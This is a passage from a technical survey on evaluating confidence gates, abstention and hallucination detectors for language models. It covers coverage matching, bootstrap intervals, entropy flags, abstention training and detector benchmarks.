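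*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) retains a fixed number of samples and breaks ties by input order. This is repeatable, but it could bias the result if easy items come first in the file.

A matched comparison does not always give a threshold that a gate can use. A threshold has to accept or reject the whole tied group, so the detector in the example could run at 20% or 80% coverage but not at 50%, unless the gate broke ties at random. *ShiftGuard* similarly describes its fixed-coverage results as summaries of the test ranking that do not identify thresholds for deployment.

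### Intervals and baselines

Gate A's two-point lead over B is ten answers out of 500. Whether that could be luck depends on how many answers the two gates share. Suppose they share 400, and A gets 60 of its other 100 right while B gets 50 of its other 100 right. The lead is then about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If they share 470, and A gets 20 of its other 30 right while B gets 10 of its other 30 right, the same lead is about 2.7 standard errors.

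A paired bootstrap accounts for the overlap. The tester draws 1,000 questions with replacement from the original 1,000, selects each gate's top 500 from that draw, and records the difference in accuracy. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. Both gates must use the same draw each time, or the shared answers won't cancel out.

Resampling should use units that are independent of each other. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) resampled whole videos, and one of its test sets had only 34. Answers to questions about the same video are likely to be right or wrong together, so treating them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow.

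Some confidence scores don't beat a random gate, which on average is as accurate on the questions it selects as the model is on all of them. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation*, DeepSeek-R1 was 85.3% accurate on all questions, but only 55.1% on the 30% where it was most confident and 11.3% on the top 10%.

A new detector faces a harder test when it is compared with the confidence score that takes the least compute. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, proposed a gate for models that write out their reasoning in steps. After each step, the method draws five short completions and uses entropy to measure how much their final answers vary. If the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next, the gate passes the model's answer. On 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, the gate passed 221 answers. Zhao then let each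 rival score pass the 221 answers it ranked highest.

| Score | Accuracy on 221 answers | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.9% | 0.398 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 62.4% | 0.368 |
| Entropy after the last step | 65.2% | 0.313 |
| Shorter chains first | 65.6% | 0.310 |
| Entropy flag | 68.8% | 0.311 |

At this coverage, the flag delivered 152 right answers, seven more than passing the shortest chains did. Chain length did as well as the flag on AURC. Measuring chain length takes no extra tokens, whereas the flag needs about 1,500 per question, so the case for the flag depends on those seven answers. Without the chain-length baseline, readers would have seen only the flag's gain of nearly six points over the random gate.

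### When one system offers only one coverage level

Zhao's flag gives only one useful level of coverage, because a chain either has the flag or does not. Models that abstain by themselves usually have the same limitation. The simplest way to compare such a fixed system with an adjustable one is at the fixed system's coverage. If the fixed system answers $k$ questions, the tester takes the $k$ highest-scoring answers from the adjustable system and compares the two error rates.

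This also helps when comparing two fixed systems that answer different numbers of questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* tested R-Tuning and TruthRL, two ways of training a model to abstain, starting from the same Qwen2.5-7B model. On TriviaQA questions, R-Tuning had a lower error rate than TruthRL but much lower coverage. The last column below gives the error rate of the starting model, gated by semantic entropy, at each method's coverage.

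| | Coverage | Selective risk | Gated starting model at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 48.6% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| TruthRL | 72.7% | 16.2% | 22.1% |

R-Tuning's error rate is four points lower than TruthRL's because R-Tuning answers fewer questions. Compared with a plain gate at each system's coverage, R-Tuning is 3.7 points worse and TruthRL is 5.9 points better. TruthRL's advantage over the gate may come from better answers as well as better abstentions, since training changed both, and matching coverage cannot separate the two effects.

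When a model itself decides which questions to decline, a tester can lower its coverage by adding a gate but cannot raise it, because the model gives no answers to the questions it declines. When *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* added a probe to TruthRL, the risk-coverage curve stopped at the model's own coverage. If gate B in the running example were such a model, a tester could reduce A to 500 answers but could not measure how B would do at 800.

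Some papers avoid matching by combining accuracy and coverage in one number. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, built a diagnostic system in which a language model talks to the patient while a separate statistical module computes the probability of each disease. The system gives a diagnosis only if the probability reaches a threshold. They plot its accuracy at many levels of coverage and show language models working alone as single points. But they rank the systems by the harmonic mean of selective accuracy and coverage:

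$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{selective accuracy} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{selective accuracy} + \text{coverage}}.$$

In the running example, gate A scores 0.747 with 800 answers and 0.621 with 500, using the same detector. Gate B scores 0.615 with 500 answers. Moving A's threshold thus changes the score about twenty times as much as replacing A with B. A system with no gate, which answers every question with 60% accuracy, scores 0.75, higher than any of these scores.

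The harmonic mean also favors a system whose threshold can be tuned to maximize it. Kesmen and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best score, but they could not do this for the models working alone.

Some of their results can be compared without the combined score. On 50 simulated patients, a small Gemini model with the statistical module diagnosed 49 and got 42 of those right (85.7%). The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro alone diagnosed 41 and got 30 right (73.2%). These counts follow from the published percentages. When one system answers more questions and is also more accurate on them, it is ahead even without matching coverage, because answering fewer would normally raise its accuracy further. With only 50 patients, however, the size of the lead is uncertain.

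### A mismatch that hid an improvement

Readers usually suspect unmatched coverage when a new method looks good, but it can also make a good method look useless, as happened in a reproduction of Zhao's study. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) ran four open models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and on the 500 problems of MATH-500, which are harder. Cochran publicly registered five hypotheses before the main runs, with a criterion for most of them. The study's anchor model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Zhao had used most.

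On the anchor model, flagged answers were again more accurate than the others, by 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500. These gaps are close to the 11.5 and 33.3 points that Zhao found on the full sets. Flagged answers were also more accurate on both sets for a Mistral and a Llama model. A graded version of the flag, which counts how often the entropy rises, predicted errors for all four models on both sets.

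Zhao's other main claim held less widely. It was that the total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict whether an answer was right. Cochran found the same for the anchor model on GSM8K, with a rank correlation of −0.018, but on MATH-500 the correlation was 0.414. Truncated reasoning chains do not seem to explain the MATH-500 correlation, which remained after raising the limit from 600 to 1,280 tokens reduced the share of chains cut off from 36% to 3.2%.

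Cochran trained a filter, a logistic regression with two inputs, on 60% of the problems. The inputs were the number of entropy rises and the agreement among the last five sampled answers. The hypothesis that depended on matched coverage was that, on the other 40%, the filter would let through a smaller share of wrong answers than the flag at the same coverage.

The original code compared the flag and the filter at different coverage. It set a threshold meant to match the flag's coverage and accepted every answer that reached it. Agreement among five samples can take only six values, so many answers had the same score and were accepted together. On GSM8K, the anchor model's coverage rose from 0.593 with the flag to 0.873 with the filter. All the intervals for the improvement included zero, which would have counted as a failed hypothesis.

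Cochran then rescored the stored results at exactly the flag's coverage, breaking ties at random and averaging over 100 draws. The table gives the reduction in selective risk in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model and problem set | Coverage: flag | Coverage: filter, original code | Reduction, original code | Reduction, exact coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (anchor), GSM8K | 0.593 | 0.873 | 1.1 (−1.2 to 3.6) | 1.4 (0.3 to 2.8) |
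| Qwen (anchor), MATH-500 | 0.110 | 0.325 | 11.9 (−4.7 to 30.9) | 15.5 (2.7 to 31.3) |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.704 | 0.740 | 0.1 (−3.2 to 3.4) | 0.9 (−2.0 to 3.6) |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.6 (−5.8 to 8.6) | 1.6 (−5.1 to 8.2) |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.503 | 0.715 | 0.7 (−2.5 to 4.3) | 4.2 (1.9 to 7.0) |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 12.2 (−4.3 to 28.3) | 14.0 (1.9 to 27.7) |

The filter met its criterion on both anchor sets, the only sets that counted toward the registered claim. It also met the criterion on both Llama sets, but not on the Mistral sets.

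The mismatch made the filter look worse because its extra answers came from lower in its ranking, where errors are more common. Here the better system had answered more questions, whereas the apparently better system in the two-gate example had answered fewer. As long as the scores carry some information, a new gate looks better than it is if it answers fewer questions than the system it is compared with, and worse if it answers more.

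The original analysis compared only error rates, so it also missed the filter's gain in coverage, which may be its most useful property. On GSM8K with the anchor model, the filter accepted far more answers than the flag and was still slightly more accurate on them, at 88.7% against 87.6%. This gave about 130 more correct answers on the roughly 520 held-out problems. Cochran notes that even with the original code, the filter was more accurate on the answers it accepted for seven of the eight combinations of model and problem set.

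The corrected gains are real but come from only a few answers. On MATH-500, the flag passed only about 22 of the anchor model's held-out answers, so 15.5 points is three or four answers. On GSM8K, 1.4 points is about four answers out of roughly 300. Cochran chose the tie rule after discovering the mismatch, but had little room to pick a favourable result, because the registered plan called for matched coverage and the rule does not depend on which answers are right.

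The intervals account only for the uncertainty from choosing a sample of problems. Cochran ran each combination once, and another run might give different answers to the same problems. On Zhao's 300-problem sample, the accuracy gap was 21.9 points in the main run but 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 in three further runs.

Cochran points out another comparison in which coverage changed. Zhao had suggested saving computation by checking only the first two changes in entropy, which kept 76% of the accuracy gap. On the anchor model, Cochran found that this kept only 50% of the gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. But more answers pass a shorter check because it includes fewer steps where entropy could rise. Coverage rose from 0.563 to 0.656 on GSM8K and from 0.146 to 0.385 on MATH-500, so part of the loss in the accuracy gap comes from answering more questions.

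Coverage also depends on which problems are included. Cochran excluded any problem that yielded fewer than two usable steps, which removed 14% of Mistral's GSM8K problems and 0.2% of Llama's. The code relied on blank lines to separate steps, but the prompt only specified that each step go on its own line, and Mistral often left no blank lines. The flag passed 69.3% of Mistral's remaining problems, or about 60% of the full set.

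### A flag that almost never fires

Cochran's fourth model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. The flag passed 17 of its 1,319 chains on GSM8K (1.3%) and 3 of 500 on MATH-500 (0.6%). The reported gap implies that 14 of the 17 GSM8K chains were right, so a report that omitted coverage could claim a rise in accuracy from 34% to 82%. On MATH-500, the interval for the accuracy gap ran from −26 to +78 points. Cochran treats the collapse in coverage as the finding and declines to interpret the gaps.

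This model writes long chains, and each extra step gives the entropy another chance to rise. The 600-token limit also cut off many chains before they reached an answer, so Cochran warns against reading 34% as the model's real accuracy. The number of rises was still somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.562 on GSM8K and 0.599 on MATH-500. A count can also support several levels of coverage, whereas the flag allows only about 1% or 100%.

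### When the score and the label share samples

Entropy after the last step looked better than either the flag or the count. Its AUROC was higher than the flag's for all eight combinations of model and problem set, and higher than the count's for seven. The flag is at a disadvantage on AUROC because it has only two values, but the count is not limited in this way.

Part of the lead may come from the way Cochran graded the answers. Cochran took the most common of the five samples drawn after the last step as the model's answer, and calculated the final entropy from the same five samples. The entropy was low when all five agreed and high when they were split, in which case the graded answer might have won by a single vote. The score therefore contained information about how the graded answer was chosen, as well as about whether the model could solve the problem.

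Cochran measured the effect on 100 MATH-500 problems whose full chains were available. Grading the answer the chain itself had reached gave the same label for 85 of them.

| AUROC on 100 problems | Graded by the five samples | Graded by the chain's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 0.772 | 0.698 |
| Number of entropy rises | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| Flag | 0.541 | 0.541 |

Only the score that shared its samples with the label got worse. Its lead over the number of rises shrank from 0.112 to 0.038, a difference too small to establish with 100 problems. A tester can avoid this overlap by grading the answer the user would receive and computing the score from separate samples.

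The same problem could affect the learned filter. One of its two inputs was the agreement among those five samples, so its advantage over the flag might shrink under independent grading, even if both had exactly the same coverage. Checking this on the full problem sets would require the original chains, which the main run did not keep.

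## Models that decide for themselves when to abstain

A model that decides for itself when to abstain produces no answer to grade when it does so, and it usually gives only one operating point. Retraining it does not reliably produce others. TruthRL, one of the training methods compared in the previous section, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for an abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* trained separate Qwen2.5-7B models with different abstention rewards. At −1, where an abstention earned no more than an error, the models answered almost everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further had little consistent effect. On TriviaQA, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gave coverage of 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%.

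The instruction or training may also change the answers themselves, and matching coverage cannot separate that effect from better selection.

### Separating selection from changed answers

To tell these apart, a tester can run the same questions with and without the instruction to abstain, and grade every answer. (For a trained model, the comparison run uses the model before training.) Each question then falls into one of four groups, as in this invented example:

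| Group | Questions | Right without the instruction | Right with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered both times | 780 | 520 | 550 |
| Newly withheld | 170 | 50 | – |
| Newly answered | 20 | – | 10 |
| Abstained both times | 30 | – | – |
| All questions | 1,000 | 570 of 950 answered | 560 of 800 answered |

Selective accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. If the model had chosen the same 800 questions but kept its old answers wherever it had them, it would have got 520 + 10 = 530 right, or 66.25%. Selection therefore accounts for 6.25 points of the rise, and changed answers account for the other 3.75.

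In general, let $B$ be the number of questions answered both times, with $b_1$ right in the first run and $b_2$ in the second. Let $A$ be the number newly answered, with $a$ right, and let $s_1$ be selective accuracy in the first run. Then

$$\text{change in selective accuracy} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{b_1+a}{B+A}-s_1\right)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\frac{b_2-b_1}{B+A}}_{\text{changed answers}}.$$

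Newly answered questions have no earlier answer to compare with, so counting them under selection is a convention. If there are many of them, the tester can make the model answer every question in the first run, which leaves no newly answered questions.

The selection term still includes the effect of lower coverage, so it needs a baseline. Suppose we picked 800 of the first run's answers using a confidence score that takes little compute, and 540 were right. That accuracy would be 67.5%, higher than the 66.25% from the model's own choices. Answers can also change by chance if the model samples its output, and repeating the first run shows how often that happens.

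Sorting the questions also requires a rule for what counts as an abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models that had a scoring rule but no set phrase for abstaining declared an abstention in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies. A language-model grader counted another 7.7% of replies as abstentions, though their first sentence did not declare one. A search of the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" would have counted those replies as answers.

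### What a score assumes about an abstention

Papers on abstention training often report one score over all questions, which has to give an abstention some value. Let a wrong answer be worth 0, a right answer 1 and an abstention $v$. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* works out the value that each common score implies:

| Score | Value of an abstention ($v$) | When withholding an answer improves the expected score |
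|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0, the same as a wrong answer | Never |
| Hallucination rate (another name for generalised risk) | 1, the same as a right answer | Whenever the answer might be wrong |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 0.5, midway between them | When the answer is less than 50% likely to be right |

The last column follows from the values, because withholding an answer improves the expected score when the answer's probability of being right is below $v$. The midway score suits only users who would accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong, so it is not neutral. Like generalised risk, it can reward random abstention. A model that gets 400 of 1,000 questions right scores −0.20, and withholding half of its answers at random would improve that to about −0.10.

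### Trained abstention against a gate

If the starting model answers every question, the two effects in the four-group test also give an exact formula for selective risk. At coverage $c$, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* writes it as

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. The gate in the 1,000-question example had $r_0 = 0.4$ and $c = 0.8$, and 160 of the 200 answers it withheld were wrong, so $G_{\text{dis}} = 0.8$. A gate doesn't change answers, so $G_{\text{ans}} = 0$ and the risk is 0.5 − 0 − 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.3.

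The paper used this formula to compare TruthRL with gates on the starting model at the same coverage, for three open models and three sets of factual questions. On average, the starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer. It had been wrong on 59.5% of those declined by a gate based on the average log-probability of the answer's words, and on 84.6% of those declined by a gate based on semantic entropy. TruthRL was therefore no better than the semantic entropy gate at choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage came from changes to the answers it still gave, which lowered its risk by 5.1 points on average.

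That suggests training a model solely to answer correctly, then adding a gate. The table compares this approach with three kinds of abstention training. Each row gives average selective risk at the coverage of the abstention-trained models.

| Abstention training | Risk of the trained model | Starting model with an entropy gate | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
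| TruthRL (abstention reward 0) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a gate on the untouched starting model. TruthRL did better than that gate but slightly worse than the accuracy-trained model with a probe. Across all three reward settings, the probe beat TruthRL by 1.5 points on average and had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. But that lead came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average.

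These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions, so the result may not hold for other model sizes or tasks. It still provides a fairer baseline for abstention training, which should have to outperform a gate on a model trained equally well to answer questions.

### Telling the model the scoring rule

A prompt can state the value of an abstention. Under the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so a model should answer only if its probability of being right is greater than $t$. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested whether models do this, using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training.

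At $t = 0.75$, the prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75% and stated that an abstention would score as 75% correct. A second version of the prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

The study used several measures, since a high abstention rate could have many causes:

- **Monotonicity.** If a model's confidence in its answers stays the same, it can't decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one.
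- **Utility.** This is coverage times the amount by which selective accuracy exceeds $t$, as defined earlier. Always abstaining scores zero.
- **Threshold responsiveness.** The tester shows the model its own answer, states the probability that it is right, and asks whether to give it. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 should make the model less willing to give answers whose stated probability lies between those thresholds, and should make no difference to the rest. Responsiveness is the drop in willingness for the first kind minus the drop for the second. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores $t$ scores 0.

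The extra line had a large effect on abstention, and the threshold had almost none. At $t = 0.75$, the line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it, even though the rule called for more abstention at the higher threshold. The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt stated no scoring rule.

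The individual decisions were often inconsistent too. Without the extra line, decisions violated monotonicity on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40.1% for one model version. All 12 versions had negative utility at $t = 0.75$.

Average threshold responsiveness was only 0.037, so the models barely applied the rule even when the prompt supplied the probability. This suggests that poor estimates of their own accuracy were not the only problem. But some models' decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so the test doesn't completely isolate the use of the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more (0.46 and 0.31), but their abstention on ordinary questions with the extra line rose by only about 3 points between the two thresholds.

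The study then applied the threshold outside the model. It made the model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct and took the probability the model gave to "correct". It adjusted these probabilities to match graded answers and passed only the answers whose adjusted probability was above $t$. The table gives averages over the 12 versions on the same 500 questions.

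| Threshold | Coverage: own decision | Coverage: outside threshold | Accuracy: own decision | Accuracy: outside threshold | Utility: own decision | Utility: outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

"Own decision" here means the prompt with the extra line. The outside threshold was clearly better at 0.5, where the models, deciding for themselves, withheld many answers that the rule would have allowed. The difference was within noise at 0.75 and very small at 0.9.

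The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions. When the outside score could pass only as many answers as the model gave by itself, accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher than with the model's own decisions, but every interval for the difference included zero. The outside score also had the advantage of being adjusted on graded answers from the same question sets. When the adjustments were instead fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, its utility at 0.75 was negative and lower than that of the models' own decisions.

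These comparisons also depend on how the tester handles answers that change between prompts. Without the extra line, the models withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than the outside score would have at the same coverage. That difference was about 1 in one check that allowed for changed answers and about 15 in another.

Training the model to follow thresholds had mixed results. A version of OLMo 3 trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. Asking either version for a reply of a few words raised its coverage at a threshold of 0.75 to over 90%.

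### Abstention caused by an extra option

Models sometimes abstain merely because they are offered the option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every problem had a definite answer. The researchers then repeated the problems with "Unknown" as a third option.

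Adding an "Unknown" option to the logic problems lowered average accuracy by 19.8 points, from 79.4% to 59.5%, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of problems. On multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect on the logic problems, so Ling and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the extra option rather than its wording.

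To test whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues reran the abstained problems without the option to abstain. About 66% of the answers were right, where guessing would give 50%. If the models knew a share $\alpha$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then $\alpha + (1-\alpha)/2 = 0.66$, so $\alpha$ is about 32%. By this estimate, in about a third of the abstentions, the option led the models to withhold an answer they knew. Ling and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the share of abstentions caused by the prompt.

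Accuracy here counts every abstention as wrong, so the 19.8-point drop does not measure harm. On the problems the models answered, accuracy rose from 79% to about 91%. If the rerun is used to estimate how many withheld answers had been right, about 7 points of this rise came from the models' choice of which problems to answer and 4 from changed answers.

Accuracy fell the most for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder of the two problem sets, from 61.9% to 23.2%. When forced to answer the problems it had declined, it got 52.5% right, which is no better than a coin toss. Most users would probably prefer an abstention to a guess, so this may be one of the more reasonable uses of the option, despite the drop in accuracy.

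Choosing "Unknown" also may not always have been an abstention. Both problem sets come from collections in which "Unknown" is the correct label when the premises don't settle the conclusion. When asked to explain their choices, the models cited the problem itself as the reason at least 94.6% of the time, so some models may have made a logical error instead of expressing doubt.

Training also seems to contribute. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the two smallest models choose "Unknown" more often but had little effect on the two larger ones.

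### Training the confidence score

Training can also improve a model's confidence score while leaving the threshold outside the model, which preserves the full risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* takes this approach with RLSR, a method that uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on AURC to train a model to state a confidence with each answer.

In each training step, the method pools 1,536 answers to different questions and ranks them by stated confidence. A right answer is rewarded by its AURC weight, and a wrong one is penalized by the same weight. In a pool of ten, the weight would be 2.93 for the most confident answer and 0.1 for the least confident. Ordinary AURC only penalizes errors, so adding a reward for right answers encourages the model to state higher confidence in them.

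The paper compared RLSR with training on accuracy alone and with RLCR, which also rewards realistic confidence. These are AURC values for Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is better:

| Training questions | Test | Untrained | Accuracy only | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step factual questions) | In-domain | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA | Out-of-domain | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
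| BigMath (maths problems) | In-domain | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BigMath | Out-of-domain | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

RLSR was best in all four tests. The trained models typically had similar accuracy when they answered every question, so most of RLSR's advantage over the other two came from ranking its answers better. After training on HotpotQA, RLSR's accuracy at 10% coverage was 66.0% in-domain, compared with 53.5% for RLCR. On the out-of-domain sets, its accuracy at the same coverage was 62.0%, only 3 points above the untrained model's.

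This may mean little at a strict target, as a medical test shows. The models trained on HotpotQA got 57% to 59% of MedQA questions right, and the paper set thresholds on one half of the questions to reach 75% accuracy on the other. RLSR reached 78.9% but answered only 3.0% of questions, or about 38 of 1,273. RLCR missed the target, with 72.2% accuracy at 1.4% coverage. It got about 13 of 18 answers right and would have met the target with one more of the 18 correct.

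RLSR's advantage over RLCR is not yet secure. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, adapted RLSR to their own training setup and found that its AURC was worse than RLCR's in all four of their tests. In the out-of-domain test after maths training, RLSR's accuracy was also 13 points lower, so poorer answers may explain much of the gap there. Accuracy was within 3 points in the other three tests. Rodriguez and Rohrbach had an interest in their own method doing well, and their HotpotQA test was evidently much easier, since RLCR's AURC was 0.061 on it, against 0.51 in the RLSR paper.

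CARE calculates the threshold that would meet each of several error limits on a batch of answers, then rewards the model for placing right answers above those thresholds and wrong ones below. At a 5% error limit, CARE's coverage on the in-domain maths sets was 42.4%, compared with 0.8% for RLCR and zero for the paper's version of RLSR.

Models tend to state round confidence values such as 0.8 or 0.9, which can produce tied scores. Ties can make a strict error limit impossible to meet, so they could explain some of the very low figures. CARE therefore also rewards varied confidence values. Removing the reward for spreading them across the whole range cut coverage at the 5% limit from 42.4% to 20.1%. A smaller Gemma model did worse, with coverage of only 0.7% on the same maths sets. These figures use the threshold that turned out best on the test answers, so a model using a threshold fixed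 beforehand might exceed the 5% limit or answer fewer questions.

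## Testing a detector on stored answers

An offline test shows how a gate would have performed on questions that the model has already answered. It has six steps, and their order matters because each step may use only what earlier steps have fixed.

1. Generate answers with the model and settings that will run in deployment.
2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Split the questions into training, calibration and test sets.
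4. Fit the detector on the training set, and choose its layer and regularisation there too.
5. Set the threshold on the calibration set.
6. Score the test set once.

Much of the evidence on these steps comes from research on hallucination detection, the task of finding answers that are false or that the supplied documents don't support.

### Generating the answers

The stored answers should come from the model that will run in deployment, with the same prompt, sampling temperature, length limit and numeric precision. Otherwise the test evaluates a different system. A tester can check this by rerunning a few hundred questions under the deployed settings and comparing the accuracy and the spread of scores with those of the stored answers.

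Even a seemingly harmless setting like numerical precision can affect a detector's test results. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, fitted probes to hidden states stored in 16-bit precision. When they accidentally used different precisions for fitting and testing during development, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

Inconsistent settings also make published scores hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) list the models and datasets on which 16 detectors were first tested, and few match. They ran all the detectors on the same generated answers, with the same labels and splits, for four open models, but they didn't measure how much the original differences affected the published scores. The table gives the average AUROC on question answering for four of the detectors. SAPLMA and PRISM are probes trained on labelled answers, perplexity is based on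 the probability the model gave to its own words, and self-evaluation means asking the model whether its answer is right.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| PRISM | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |

When PRISM and SAPLMA are tested on the same model, PRISM leads by 1 point in one comparison and trails by 2 to 7 points in the other three. If one paper had tested PRISM on Llama-3.1-8B and another had tested SAPLMA on Qwen3-14B, PRISM would have looked 8 points better.

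Li and colleagues adapted some detectors to run on every task in a shared benchmark. MIND, for example, was designed to learn without correctness labels, but they trained their version on such labels, so its score does not describe the original method.

### Supplied answers and generated answers

Many detector tests use a dataset that supplies right and wrong answers to each question, instead of having the model generate its own. They feed these answers to the model and read its hidden states. This takes little compute, and the labels come with the data. But a gate on a model's own output will receive only answers that the model wrote.

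A model's own wrong answers are ones to which it assigned a fairly high probability, whereas a dataset's wrong answer may be something the model would never generate. A probe trained on supplied answers might therefore learn to recognise text that the model considers improbable, which is little help in detecting the model's own mistakes. Supplied pairs also include both a right and a wrong answer to every question, so a question's difficulty doesn't help predict whether an answer is right. With generated answers, hard questions have more wrong answers, and a gate can legitimately use that.

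Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied what probes learn from supplied answers. They subtracted the average hidden state for right answers from the average for wrong ones and scored each answer by its position along the resulting direction. This score had an average AUROC of 0.834 across three models and three datasets. A logistic regression on the full hidden state reached 0.952.

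They also ran a small pilot with generated answers, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On supplied answers, a full probe at its best layer had an AUROC of 0.943. When they applied the direction learned from supplied answers to the hidden states of generated ones, AUROC was 0.477. With 447 right and 370 wrong answers, that is about one standard error below 0.5, so the direction was no better than chance. The direction was also almost at right angles to the corresponding one in the generated answers.

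The drop from 0.943 to 0.477 overstates the loss, because the first figure is for a full probe and the second is for a single direction. A fairer starting point is 0.815, which the direction alone scored on supplied TruthfulQA answers with the base version of the same model. The drop from 0.815 to 0.477 is still large.

The pilot therefore shows that a direction learned from supplied answers can fail completely on generated ones. It doesn't show whether a probe trained on generated answers would also fail, because Lee and colleagues didn't report a score for one. Other studies have trained such probes with some success. SAPLMA scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering in the table above, and the correctness probe that Phillips and colleagues tested was also trained on generated answers. It is therefore better to train and test a probe on the kind of answers the gate will be used on.

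### Signals created by the benchmark

A dataset can also make detection too easy. If one process produces the right answers and another the wrong ones, the two groups may differ in wording, and a probe can learn the wording. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested for this with 22 detectors, 12 open models and six datasets. The detectors included probes trained on labels, hidden-state scores that need no labels, methods that compare repeated samples, and scores based on the model's probabilities or its judgement of its own answer.

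They report that four of the six datasets put both a right and a wrong answer in the model's input. As a control, they calculated a score from the similarity in wording between the hallucinated and reference answers, without using the model. A detector that barely beats this control may be responding only to the text. The control is only a diagnostic because it needs the reference answer, which a gate in live use would not have.

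The table shows some of the paper's AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B, the only model tested with every detector. DRIFT is the paper's own probe, which uses the differences between hidden states at several layers. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions among ten further answers.

| | HaluEval (supplied) | TruthfulQA (supplied) | HaluBench (freely written) | RAGTruth (freely written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
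| Text control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

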